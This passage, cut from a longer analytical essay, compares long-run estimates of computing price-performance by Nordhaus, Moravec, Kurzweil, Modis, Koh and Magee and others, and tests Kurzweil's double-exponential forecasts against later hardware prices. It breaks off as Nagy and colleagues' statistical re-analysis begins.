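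The versions also differ in their average growth rates for the period since the war. The average is 55 percent a year from 1940 in the 2001 draft, 48 percent in the 2002 draft and 45 percent from 1945 in the paper. The paper's 45 percent is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of 57 percent, so the figures don't show a steady downward revision.

The break is a serious problem for any attempt to draw one smooth curve from 1900. An exponential fitted to the whole record doubles every 3.6 years, which is far too fast for the period before the war and slower than the growth in any period after it. A curve that steepens smoothly, like the one Ray Kurzweil drew through the twentieth century, fits better. However, part of its steepening comes from the single switch from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. Extending the curve assumes that growth will keep accelerating, but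 Nordhaus's post-war rates fell for forty years, jumped, and fell again.

### Why official prices fell more slowly

Nordhaus's price of computing fell almost twice as fast as the official price of personal computers. He offered two explanations, that the official indexes valued components and that a computer contains much besides its processor. His own comparison table supports the second, since the official index for semiconductors fell by 50.5 percent a year between 1990 and 2004, close to the 51 to 58 percent he found for computing.

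The processor made up 27 percent of the price of the late-2005 Dell that Nordhaus used as an example. If processors got cheaper at Nordhaus's fastest rate while whole computers got cheaper at the official rate of 30 percent a year, the other parts got cheaper by about 20 percent a year, which is believable for drives, ports, software and assembly. Both figures can therefore be roughly right, because the official one measures the price of a whole computer and Nordhaus's measures the price of computing power.

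### Comparison with other series

*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, compared the 2001 draft with three other records. The draft's rate of 55 percent a year means a tenfold gain about every 5 years. A series by Rieber and Muehlhauser, measured in MIPS per dollar, shows about the same growth. This agreement is weak confirmation, because both sources rely heavily on Moravec's data. AI Impacts considered one of the other records, a table on Wikipedia, dubious.

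Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made a separate estimate in 2008 for a report on simulating brains, using processor prices compiled by John McCallum. According to AI Impacts, they found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9) and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2). These rates correspond to doubling times of 20 and 28 months. Like Nordhaus, they found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s and faster growth afterward.

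AI Impacts treated this estimate as more independent because McCallum's database doesn't seem to draw directly on Moravec. It is less independent of Nordhaus, who also took much of his later data from McCallum. The gap between the two measures matters more for forecasts, because over forty years a doubling time of 20 months gives 24 doublings and one of 28 months gives 17, a difference of about a hundredfold in total growth.

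AI Impacts also thought that the vertical axis of the main cost chart in the 2001 draft was mislabeled, because its scale differed from other sources, such as Moravec, by about seven orders of magnitude. Such an error would shift every point equally, so it would not change the growth rate, but any date read off the chart would be wrong. Seven orders of magnitude are about 23 doublings, or 35 years at 18 months per doubling.

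The 2007 paper does not seem to have this problem. A million units of its computing power, done by hand, take a million seconds, or 278 hours. The paper prices them at $458 in 2006 dollars, or $1.65 an hour, which is a plausible nineteenth-century wage.

### Weak points

Nordhaus and his research assistant Eric Weese found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of the speed of early machines differed by up to a factor of three. An error that large at either end of 1900–1940 would change the growth rate by 2.7 percentage points a year, which is more than the measured growth rate itself.

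The speed of an abacus also depended on the operator's skill. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, a Japanese postal official with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events. Nordhaus estimated that the champion was about 4.5 times as fast as a person calculating by hand, but that someone who had just passed the lowest abacus licensing exam was only about 10 percent faster.

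In Rieber and Muehlhauser's series, computing per dollar grew tenfold about every 20 years before the 1940s, so "no progress before the war" is too strong a reading. That growth, a doubling every six years, was still four times slower than after the war, so the break appears in both series.

The SPEC benchmark includes simulations of quantum physics that few households run, and it gives every task equal weight regardless of how much people use it. Nordhaus compared his measure with WorldBench, a test based on ordinary office programs. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew by 62 percent a year on his measure and 52 percent on WorldBench, both in logarithmic terms. Over ten years the difference adds up to a factor of 2.7. Two office tests also gave different results for the same 30 computers over 11 months. Measured improvement was 24 percent a year on WorldBench and 38 percent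 on SYSmark98, and the publishers could not explain the difference.

Nordhaus argued that, if anything, his index understates progress. Many modern tasks were impossible on early machines at any price, so an index based on today's tasks would have fallen even faster. This is true of what computers can do, but the office software of the 1990s didn't necessarily speed up as much as the index fell.

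Errors could also have built up where one measure joins the next. To check, the economist Ray Fair timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell on a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60. Nordhaus put these times into Moravec's formula and reported a speed 470 billion times that of a clerk, close to the 410 billion on the chained scale. But the formula printed in the paper gives only about 150 billion, assuming 32-bit words and the 256 megabytes of memory that the 2002 draft lists for such a Dell. The chained scale may therefore be off by a factor of almost three, which would change the annual growth rate since 1850 by only about 0.6 percentage points.

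Many of the post-war prices come from catalogs, surveys and magazine advertisements, which do not show the discounts that customers negotiated. Nordhaus's 2002 draft lists the VAX at $256,000 and a smaller Digital computer at $28,000, while McCallum lists them at $500,000 and $5,200. The price given for the Zuse Z1, a German machine of 1938, is the cost of rebuilding it in the 1980s. For EDSAC, a Cambridge computer of 1949, the evidence showed only that the cost was between £2,500 and $1 million, so Nordhaus kept Moravec's figure of $100,000.

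The capital charge understates the cost of modern computers because it assumes 10 percent depreciation. That rate is reasonable for an adding machine, but a computer loses value much faster when equally powerful ones get 36 percent cheaper every year. Counting that loss would roughly triple the annual capital charge for modern machines and barely change it for the old ones.

None of these errors comes near a factor of a trillion. The long post-war trend and the break in trend are reliable. The growth rate of a single decade is much less certain, and the pre-war slope is close to guesswork.

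### From 2000 to 2022

Coyle and Hampton (2023), two economists at Cambridge, extended Nordhaus's work in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* by matching SPEC scores for processors with their prices from 2000 to 2022. They linked successive SPEC versions using computers that had scores in both. They priced only the processor, whereas Nordhaus priced the whole computer.

Their growth rates can't be compared directly with Nordhaus's, because they used base-10 logarithms and he used natural logarithms. The 19.5 percent a year that they report for 2000–2005 is 45 percent by his measure and 57 percent as ordinary growth. The table shows their results as doubling times of computing per dollar.

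| Hardware | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, average of four SPEC measures | 18 months | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| Processors, many integer tasks at once | 14 months | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Graphics chips (from 2006) | – | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |

The average for 2015–2022 understates the improvement because it includes a measure of how fast a computer finishes a single scientific task, and by that measure computing became more expensive. Newer processors gain speed mostly by adding cores, separate units that work in parallel, which do little to speed up a single task. The second row is a better guide to what a server can do, and it also shows a marked slowdown.

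In Coyle and Hampton's estimates, the cost of computing fell half as fast on average after 2005 as before, and the change was statistically significant on three of the four measures. This contradicts their conclusion that the decline slowed only after the mid-2010s. They also describe a likely cause of the earlier slowdown. Until about 2004, engineers could fit more transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption. When that stopped, heat kept clock speeds from rising much further.

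Graphics chips, which do many calculations in parallel, kept improving faster. Their effect on the overall trend depends on their share of all computing, which nobody had measured, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. The combined cost halved about every 16 years after 2015 if graphics chips made up 5 percent of use by 2022, and every 3.6 years if they made up 50 percent.

Nordhaus's 2002 draft included a forecast that the journal version left out. He took 10^15 FLOP/s as the capacity of the human brain and assumed that computing would keep improving by 80 percent a year. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed within six years and a $2,000 machine to reach it by 2025. The first date was almost exactly right, as IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOP/s in mid-2008. Whether the second was right depends on the type of hardware and the numerical precision used. Nvidia's RTX 5090,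 a graphics card that went on sale for $1,999 in 2025, performs about 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, a tenth of the target, and passes 10^15 only with the much less precise numbers that some AI models use. An ordinary desktop processor of that year, the kind of chip behind Nordhaus's trend, performs a few trillion operations per second, which is hundreds of times too slow.

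## Kurzweil's double exponential and the dates drawn from it

Ray Kurzweil's well-known chart of computing since 1900 shows, on a logarithmic axis, how many calculations per second $1,000 buys. He published one version in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a longer one in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil drew a single curve that steepens throughout the century, whereas Nordhaus found a sharp break around the Second World War. Kurzweil extended his curve to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049.

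### Moravec's earlier projection

Much of this goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose speed formula Nordhaus used for early machines. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) plots the MIPS per $1,000 of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. By his account, computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s, so the points curve upward on a logarithmic chart.

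Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions per second, or 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

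The size ratio looks too high, because Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square, when it is a disc three to four centimeters across. Correcting this would lower the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Moravec checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check is close to circular.

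The projection's $1,000 figure is an economic assumption. Moravec argued that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person, and that humanlike machines would make sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

His earlier forecasts had different targets and different budgets, which Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, later set out.

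| Time of forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020–2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 | About 2030 |

The last increase in the brain estimate came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by neuron count. Between the last two rows, the required speed rose tenfold and the target price fell to a tenth, so the required speed per dollar rose a hundredfold. The predicted date hardly moved because Moravec's new data showed prices falling faster than before.

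### The machines on the chart

Kurzweil sorted his machines into five technologies, or "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over as the old one levels off. The machines include the punched-card equipment of the early US censuses, a British codebreaking machine from the Second World War and the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election victory in 1952. For most of the century nobody could buy $1,000 worth of such a machine, so for the chart Kurzweil divided the speed of a computer costing hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars by its price.

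The source notes for the 2005 chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, have 16 entries. Twelve are web pages, many of them hobbyists' chronologies or online museums such as the Machine Room and the Mind Machine Web Museum. One required a password. The other entries are books and a history journal. Two entries are Moravec's, his data file and his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The notes don't link any particular machine to its source, so a reader who doubts a price or a speed can't easily trace it.

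The chart's earliest point is labeled the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never finished, so its speed and price around 1900 can only be guesses. Tuomi disputed the chart's data points in a second paper, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003), and Kurzweil defended the chart in a written reply. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced a public debate among Kurzweil, Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton.

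On a chart that covers fourteen powers of ten in the twentieth century, one bad point has little effect on the overall rise but can have a large effect on the bend. The evidence that growth started slowly comes from the few machines from before 1940, which have the worst data. If those data are wrong, or if Nordhaus is right that there was one sudden break, the chart gives much less reason to expect growth to keep accelerating.

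Kurzweil also chose leading machines, so his chart is close to a series of successive records. That choice is reasonable for predicting when somebody will first be able to buy a given amount of computing.

### The model in the 2005 appendix

Kurzweil derived the shape of the curve in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). It has two main variables. V is the speed of computation per unit of cost, and W is "world knowledge" about how to design and build computers. The first assumption is that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

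V = c₁W

The second is that computers help people gain knowledge, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows by a fixed percentage each year, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), an ordinary exponential. V is proportional to W, so it grows at the same percentage rate.

To get faster growth, Kurzweil added the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumed that these grow exponentially too:

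N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to both resources and computing power, dW/dt = c₂NV. After substitution this becomes dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t))

The exponent itself grows exponentially, which makes this a double exponential.

Kurzweil considered his first assumption conservative because inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double the speed, together they quadruple it. But he never measured W or proposed a unit for it. Because he assumed that W is proportional to V, W drops out of the model, leaving the claim that the percentage growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to N, the resources spent on computing.

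Kurzweil did not test that claim, and his own numbers contradict it. In the formula he fitted to the chart, the growth rate rises 3.6-fold between 1900 and 2005. For the model to hold, spending on computing must therefore have grown only 3.6-fold over the same period. Kurzweil put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would mean some $280 billion a year in 1900, when there was no computer industry.

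The model could still hold if returns to spending diminished strongly. If spending grew a thousandfold, for example, the growth rate rose roughly as the sixth root of spending. That would fit the evidence that chipmakers needed ever more researchers to keep up the pace of Moore's law. But a forecast from such a model would also require a forecast of spending, which can't be derived from the century chart.

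Kurzweil also considered equations in which knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. He rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data seemed to match a double exponential. His "Singularity" is a metaphor for very rapid change, which he expects around 2045, rather than a point where a curve goes to infinity.

### The fitted formula

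The appendix prints this formula for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The three fitted numbers in Kurzweil's curve are 11.00, 6.00 and 20.40. The first sets a floor of 10^−11, which the curve approaches in the distant past. The curve is 6 powers of ten above that floor in 1900 and 20.4 in 2000, so its height above the floor, counted in powers of ten, grows by a factor of 20.40/6.00 = 3.4 per century.

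For 2023, the time since 1900 is 1.23 centuries, and 3.4 raised to the power 1.23 is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so S is about 1.1 × 10^16. The doubling time in any year is 4.1 years divided by 3.4^((Year − 1900)/100).

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
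| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 9 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil took 10^16 calculations per second as the capacity of a human brain. By the formula, that capacity costs $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037. He counted the human race as ten billion brains, or 10^26 calculations per second, and the formula puts the cost of that capacity at $1,000 in 2049.

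The appendix has no margins of error for these dates, and the choice of floor alone can move them by many years. Suppose the floor is 10^−20 instead of 10^−11, and the curve still passes through Kurzweil's values for 1900 and 2000. The heights are then 15 and 29.4 powers of ten, and the formula becomes

S = 10^(15 × 1.96^((Year − 1900)/100) − 20)

This is also a double exponential. Between 1900 and 2000 it stays within a factor of about nine of Kurzweil's curve, a modest gap given the quality of the early data. But it gives 2 × 10^14 for 2023, about fifty times less than Kurzweil's formula, and it reaches the human-race level in 2066. The floor is an arbitrary choice made with hindsight, but the comparison shows that two curves that look similar over one century can give dates almost two decades apart in the next.

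### How the brain estimate sets the date

Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second is an estimate for reproducing what each region of the brain does, without copying its cells. The appendix gives 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection. That figure is the product of 10^11 neurons, 10^3 connections per neuron, 10^2 signals per second and 10^3 calculations per signal.

| Brain estimate | Basis | Year in Kurzweil's formula |
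|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec, scaled up from the retina | 2017 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, function of brain regions | 2023 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, every connection | 2032 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, but the dates differ by only 15 years because the formula grows so fast. With a constant doubling time of 16 months, the same factor would separate the dates by 22 years.

These estimates concern only hardware, so they do not establish that a fast enough machine would think like a person. Moravec and Kurzweil both expected the software to need separate work.

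### Hardware in 2023 and after

The formula's first date, 2023, has passed, so the formula can be checked against actual prices. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several chips of that year. The table combines the post's figures with corrections from its comments. The RTX 4090 and RX 7600 are consumer graphics cards, the H100 is Nvidia's chip for AI data centers, and the TPU v5e is a Google AI chip whose price is the post's estimate.

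| Hardware | Arithmetic | Operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 190-fold |
| AMD RX 7600 | 32-bit | 7.9 × 10^13 | 130-fold |
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit, sparse | 6.5 × 10^13 | 150-fold |
| Google TPU v5e | 8-bit | 8.3 × 10^13 | 120-fold |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit, sparse | 1.3 × 10^14 | 80-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 24-fold |
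| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit, sparse | 8.3 × 10^14 | 12-fold |

The RTX 4090 appears three times at the same price, with results that differ by up to a factor of 16. It handles 8-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones because 8-bit arithmetic needs less circuitry. "Sparse" speeds are twice as high again because the chip can skip half the multiplications when the numbers contain zeros in a suitable pattern. The post had listed the card's general-purpose speed as an 8-bit speed, and a commenter corrected it.

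32-bit arithmetic is the fairer comparison on a chart that goes back to mechanical calculators, because those machines worked with numbers of several digits, whereas an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. Many AI models run well with 8-bit numbers, though, so the lower precision does reduce the computation they need. At either precision, the formula was too optimistic for 2023. Both comparisons also use peak speeds and include the price of the graphics card but not the rest of the computer.

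The gap then widened. For 2026 the formula gives 1.1 × 10^17 operations per second per $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in 2025, performs about 5 × 10^13 in 32-bit arithmetic, a factor of 2,000 below the formula. That is practically the same as the RTX 4090. With sparse 4-bit numbers the RTX 5090 reaches about 1.7 × 10^15, still a factor of 65 below. Inflation since 2005 accounts for less than a factor of two.

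Moravec's forecast did much better. It required $1,000 to buy 10^14 instructions per second before 2030, and the graphics cards of 2023 were already at or near that speed. But Moravec meant general-purpose speed. He rated Deep Blue at only about 1,000 MIPS outside chess, far below the 3 million MIPS of its special chess chips. By that standard, an ordinary desktop processor is a better comparison than a graphics card, and it was still well short of 10^14 instructions per second.

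The H100 also falls short of Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory, which was 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The chip costs thirty times his budget but has 80 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of that amount. Moravec observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, but that ratio no longer holds for such chips.

### The 2024 book

Kurzweil published a new version of the chart in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). It begins in 1939 and shows the best price-performance achieved up to 2023, in constant dollars. He describes the line as "roughly straight" and the doubling time as about sixteen months. According to a note on the chart, it covers only programmable computers, to make the machines easier to compare, and approximate figures for older devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s.

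The 2024 curve is therefore an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil started it in 1939, which left out the weakest data but also the slow early growth that contributed most to the old curve's upward bend.

The book also gives a figure that can be used to test the 2005 formula, though Kurzweil doesn't present it as a test. He writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had 18 years earlier, when *The Singularity Is Near* came out. This is one doubling every 16 months. The formula gives a 220,000-fold increase over the same period, or one doubling every 12 months. The growth Kurzweil reports is therefore about one-twentieth of what he had projected.

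His figures still show some acceleration. He puts the gain since 1959 at 1.6 trillion-fold. Dividing out the 11,200-fold gain after 2005 leaves a factor of about 140 million for 1959–2005, or one doubling every 20 months. The doubling time then shortened to 16 months, but under the formula it would have fallen from an average of 18 months to 12. Both measured rates depend on which machines begin and end the period, so the difference between 20 and 16 months is weak evidence of acceleration.

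If the constant 16-month rate continues from the H100's 8-bit figure for 2023, the dates for reaching the brain and human-race targets are much later than those in the 2005 book.

| Target | Kurzweil's formula | Same form, lower floor | Doubling every 16 months from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2030 | 2031 |
| One brain for one cent | 2037 | 2049 | 2054 |
| Human race for $1,000 | 2049 | 2066 | 2076 |

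Kurzweil nevertheless kept his two most famous dates. He expects that by 2029 AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text. He expects the Singularity by 2045, and writes that the world has "kept on schedule".

The 2029 date could prove right even though the hardware formula was wrong. When Kurzweil first published it in 1999, many observers thought a machine would never pass the test, but by May 2022 the consensus forecast on the site Metaculus matched his. The $1,000 threshold has mattered less than he and Moravec assumed, because AI companies have spent billions of dollars on computers. The 2045 date depends more on decades of further growth, so the change from a steepening curve to a straight line should have made Kurzweil less confident of it.

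### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis criticized Kurzweil's 2005 projections in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He complained that Kurzweil printed a value of R² beside his exponential fits as if it showed that the fits were good. R² measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, with 1 being a perfect correlation. Modis pointed out that a steep line and an almost flat one can have a correlation of 1 with each other.

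That example is somewhat unfair, because an ordinary regression fits the slope to the data, but the underlying complaint is sound. Almost any quantity that has risen for decades will give a high R² with an exponential, so a high R² is not evidence that an exponential fits better than another rising curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gave a better example: the size of the US economy, to which Kurzweil had fitted an exponential with an R² close to 1. On a chi-square measure, which adds up the squared misses and is lower for a better fit, an S-curve scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250.

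Modis also objected that Kurzweil did not check his data or estimate their uncertainty. His evidence came from another chart in the book, which shows milestones in evolution and history coming closer and closer together. Kurzweil claimed 15 independent sources for that chart, but Modis said that 14 of the lists came from his own research, including one that consisted of his own guesses, and that the last was an average of 13 of the others. This is a reason to have someone else check the data in the computing chart, though it does not show that the chart is wrong.

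Modis's main argument was that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. He thought Kurzweil got a double exponential only because Kurzweil divided one S-curve, the rising performance of processors, by another, their falling cost. This can produce an upward bend on a logarithmic plot, because the ratio grows only as fast as performance while cost is flat, then at the sum of the two rates once cost starts to fall exponentially. But the curve bends upward only once, then runs straight, and eventually flattens as performance nears its ceiling. It would look much like Nordhaus's break and would give no reason to expect endless acceleration. Modis did not fit this curve to the computing data, however, so it remains only a possible explanation.

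Kurzweil accepted that every technology levels off, but expected new technologies to keep replacing old ones until long after the Singularity. Modis replied that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Growth probably will reach such a ceiling eventually, but his argument doesn't establish when.

The weakest part of Modis's case was his attempt to set a limit on future growth. Kurzweil had written of a "knee" where exponential growth becomes explosive. Modis showed correctly that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent corner moves whenever someone rescales the chart, but he still based his limit on it. From examples such as oil production and world population, he concluded that at most a hundredfold growth remains after the knee. Kurzweil had placed the knee at about the time of his 2005 book. By Kurzweil's count, computing per dollar has grown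 11,200-fold since then, so the rule fails badly if applied from that date. Modis himself applied it to supercomputers from 2045, so nobody can test his version yet.

His other ceilings were also too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to increase at most eightfold. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion, which would put the ceiling near 25 billion. A single piece of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell has 104 billion. He also thought that internet use had peaked at 72 percent of Americans and would level off at 33 percent of people outside the United States and the European Union. By 2023 about two-thirds of the world's population was online. It is much harder to tell from the early part of a curve where growth will level off than to recognize that it must.

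### Does the curve still bend upward?

Many people have updated Kurzweil's chart. The best-known versions are by the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who posted one with Kurzweil's permission in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) and later extended it to 2016. He called the chart "the most important chart in technology business" and described the curve as a double exponential that had held for over a century.

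Jurvetson's later versions replace Intel processors with graphics chips and then with specialized AI chips. This follows the record but changes what the chart measures, because the newest chips are rated by their speed on 8-bit numbers. The last point on the version covering 128 years is a 2026 forecast for a chip from a company he had invested in. The total improvement he quotes rose from 10^19 in a version covering 125 years to 10^21 in the one covering 128. A hundredfold gain in three years would be a doubling every five or six months, much faster than hardware prices fall by any ordinary measure. Rounding, the forecast chip and changes in the kind of arithmetic probably explain most of the increase.

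The 2023 LessWrong post argued more explicitly for the upward bend. Its author had kept updating the chart and argued that it was still on trend. Other researchers were finding doubling times of two to three years, which the author thought was because they looked only at recent chips, a single technology on its own S-curve. A curve fitted by eye to the whole chart gave a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. From this the author expected computing to become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with 10 times under an ordinary exponential.

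The post's newest point, the RX 7600, is about 140 times below Kurzweil's formula. On a chart covering more than twenty powers of ten, that gap is only about a tenth of the height, which helps explain how the point could pass as on trend. The thousandfold forecast is also higher than the fitted rate implies. Seven years at 0.93 years per doubling gives a factor of about 180, and Kurzweil's formula gives 260. When a commenter asked about the 1,000, the author replied that it was a rough reading of the plot. To match Kurzweil's formula in 2030, the RX 7600's successors would have to improve 35,000-fold in seven years.

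The most useful objection came from a commenter who had designed chips. In a double exponential, each hundredfold gain takes less time than the one before. But in a table on Wikipedia, the first hundredfold gain in price-performance after 1997 took 6 years, the next took 9 and the latest took 11. These correspond to doubling times of about 11, 16 and 20 months, so growth was slowing. A different choice of machines could change the intervals, and AI Impacts had earlier judged a Wikipedia table of computing costs dubious.

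Defenders of the bend answered that price-performance can improve even when chips don't get faster, because prices can fall. One commenter cited reports that Nvidia kept 80 to 90 percent of the H100's price as profit, so competition might cut the price by up to a factor of ten. The chip designer replied that AMD, which made the best-value card in the post, had an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion, and so had little room to cut prices. Companies also need some of the margin to pay for designing the next chip. Even a tenfold price cut would happen only once and would equal a little over three doublings of price-performance, while the double exponential requires more than one doubling every year.

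The economist Arnold Kling had raised the more basic objection that Kurzweil's forecast requires costs to keep falling at the old rate after chips can no longer shrink and another technology replaces them. Kurzweil named several candidates but gave no reason to expect them to improve at the same pace. Economists consider it dangerous to extrapolate a series from its past values during this kind of structural change.

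Moravec answered by pointing to the mid-1970s, when engineers published many detailed explanations of why chip progress would soon end, and it then sped up. Research laboratories already had solutions, which companies developed when they needed them. The spread of graphics chips after 2005 also supports him, since it kept price-performance rising when ordinary processors slowed down. It is evidence that progress will continue in some form, but not that it will continue at a particular rate. Kurzweil's own figures show that the transition to graphics chips fell well short of the one he had projected.

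### Peer review

Kurzweil published the chart, the model and the formula in books for general readers, without prior peer review by an academic journal. Moravec's 1998 paper appeared in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which also published commentaries on it. The closest independent check of the chart's main claim is Nordhaus's peer-reviewed study, which relied partly on the same early data from Moravec and found a break instead of a smooth acceleration.

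The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked Modis and four other members of its editorial board to review the 2005 book after publication. Modis admitted that he got fed up around page 150 and stopped reading, and his review doesn't discuss the equations, which begin on page 492 and contain at least one minor error. Kurzweil gives W = exp(e^t) as the solution of dW/dt = W + W ln W, but its derivative is only W ln W. A correct solution is W = exp(e^t − 1). The two differ by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the dates, but a referee who worked through the algebra would probably have caught the error.

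## Statistical tests of the curves and of their forecasts

Kurzweil and Nordhaus fitted different curves to data on much the same machines. Statisticians can compare such curves by how closely they fit past data or, with a back-test, by how well they forecast. Most published comparisons cover only the fit, which is the easier test to pass.

### Six long series

Koh and Magee assembled records going back more than a century for two papers titled *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, one on information technology (2006) and one on energy (2008). They classified technologies by function, so punch cards and optical disks belong to the same series because both store information. For information technology, they measured three functions, each with and without taking cost into account.

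| Function | Performance | Performance per dollar | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Bits per unit of volume | Bits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape and disks, optical disks |
| Transport | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second per kilometer per dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | MIPS | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators to supercomputers |

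Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the six series, five of which start in the nineteenth century, with prices in 2004 dollars. They found growth of 19 to 37 percent a year, with no clear sign of leveling off. If these are logarithmic rates, as in Magee's later work, the doubling times range from 22 months to a little over three and a half years. Energy technologies improved by only 3 to 13 percent a year.

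Magee, an engineer at MIT, argued that the plain exponential was the right curve. In *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) counted more than 40 long-term cases of roughly exponential progress, at rates from about 1 to 45 percent a year. Nobody except Moore had predicted any of them in advance, so a famous prediction can't be the cause of exponential progress. Magee also fitted an S-curve to Moore's original data, but it leveled off below 10,000 components per chip, and chips had about a billion by 2008.

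### Keeping only the record holders

Koh and Magee fitted their lines to record series, which leave out every machine that an earlier one had outperformed. This is practical because nobody has a complete list of the computers or cables of the past 150 years, and a record series requires only the best ones.

Selecting only record machines also affects the trend, because a record series can never fall and it rises when the number of machines rises, even if the typical machine stays the same. Suppose the logarithms of the speeds of machines on sale in a given year follow a bell curve, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of three in speed. The fastest of 10 machines will then be about 5 times as fast as the typical one, and the fastest of 1,000 about 35 times. If a database lists 10 machines for an early year and 1,000 for a late one, the record improves about 6.5-fold through selection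 alone.

That is fewer than three doublings, which hardly affects the average growth rate over a century. It affects the shape of the curve more. If most of the extra machines come late in the record, they add an upward bend that is not caused by faster progress.

A mistake can do more damage in a record series than in an ordinary one, because a speed entered too high excludes every later machine until one exceeds it. Koh and Magee's data contained a mistake in the entry for a 2001 supercomputer, the Alpha Server SC ES45. Magee confirmed it in 2009, and the researchers who re-analyzed the data removed the point.

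A record series also describes very few of the products on sale. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogs of two distributors. For each year, they found the performance level that only the top 1 percent of products reached, and they defined the frontier as the highest such level to date. Across the 29 performance measures they examined in detail, the median share of products within 25 percent of the frontier was 1.46 percent.

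### Testing the plain exponential

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, re-analyzed the six series. A straight-line fit to logarithms assumes that the trend is straight and that each machine's distance from it is independent of its neighbors'. They found that the data violated both assumptions, so they replaced the line with a more flexible curve:

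y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

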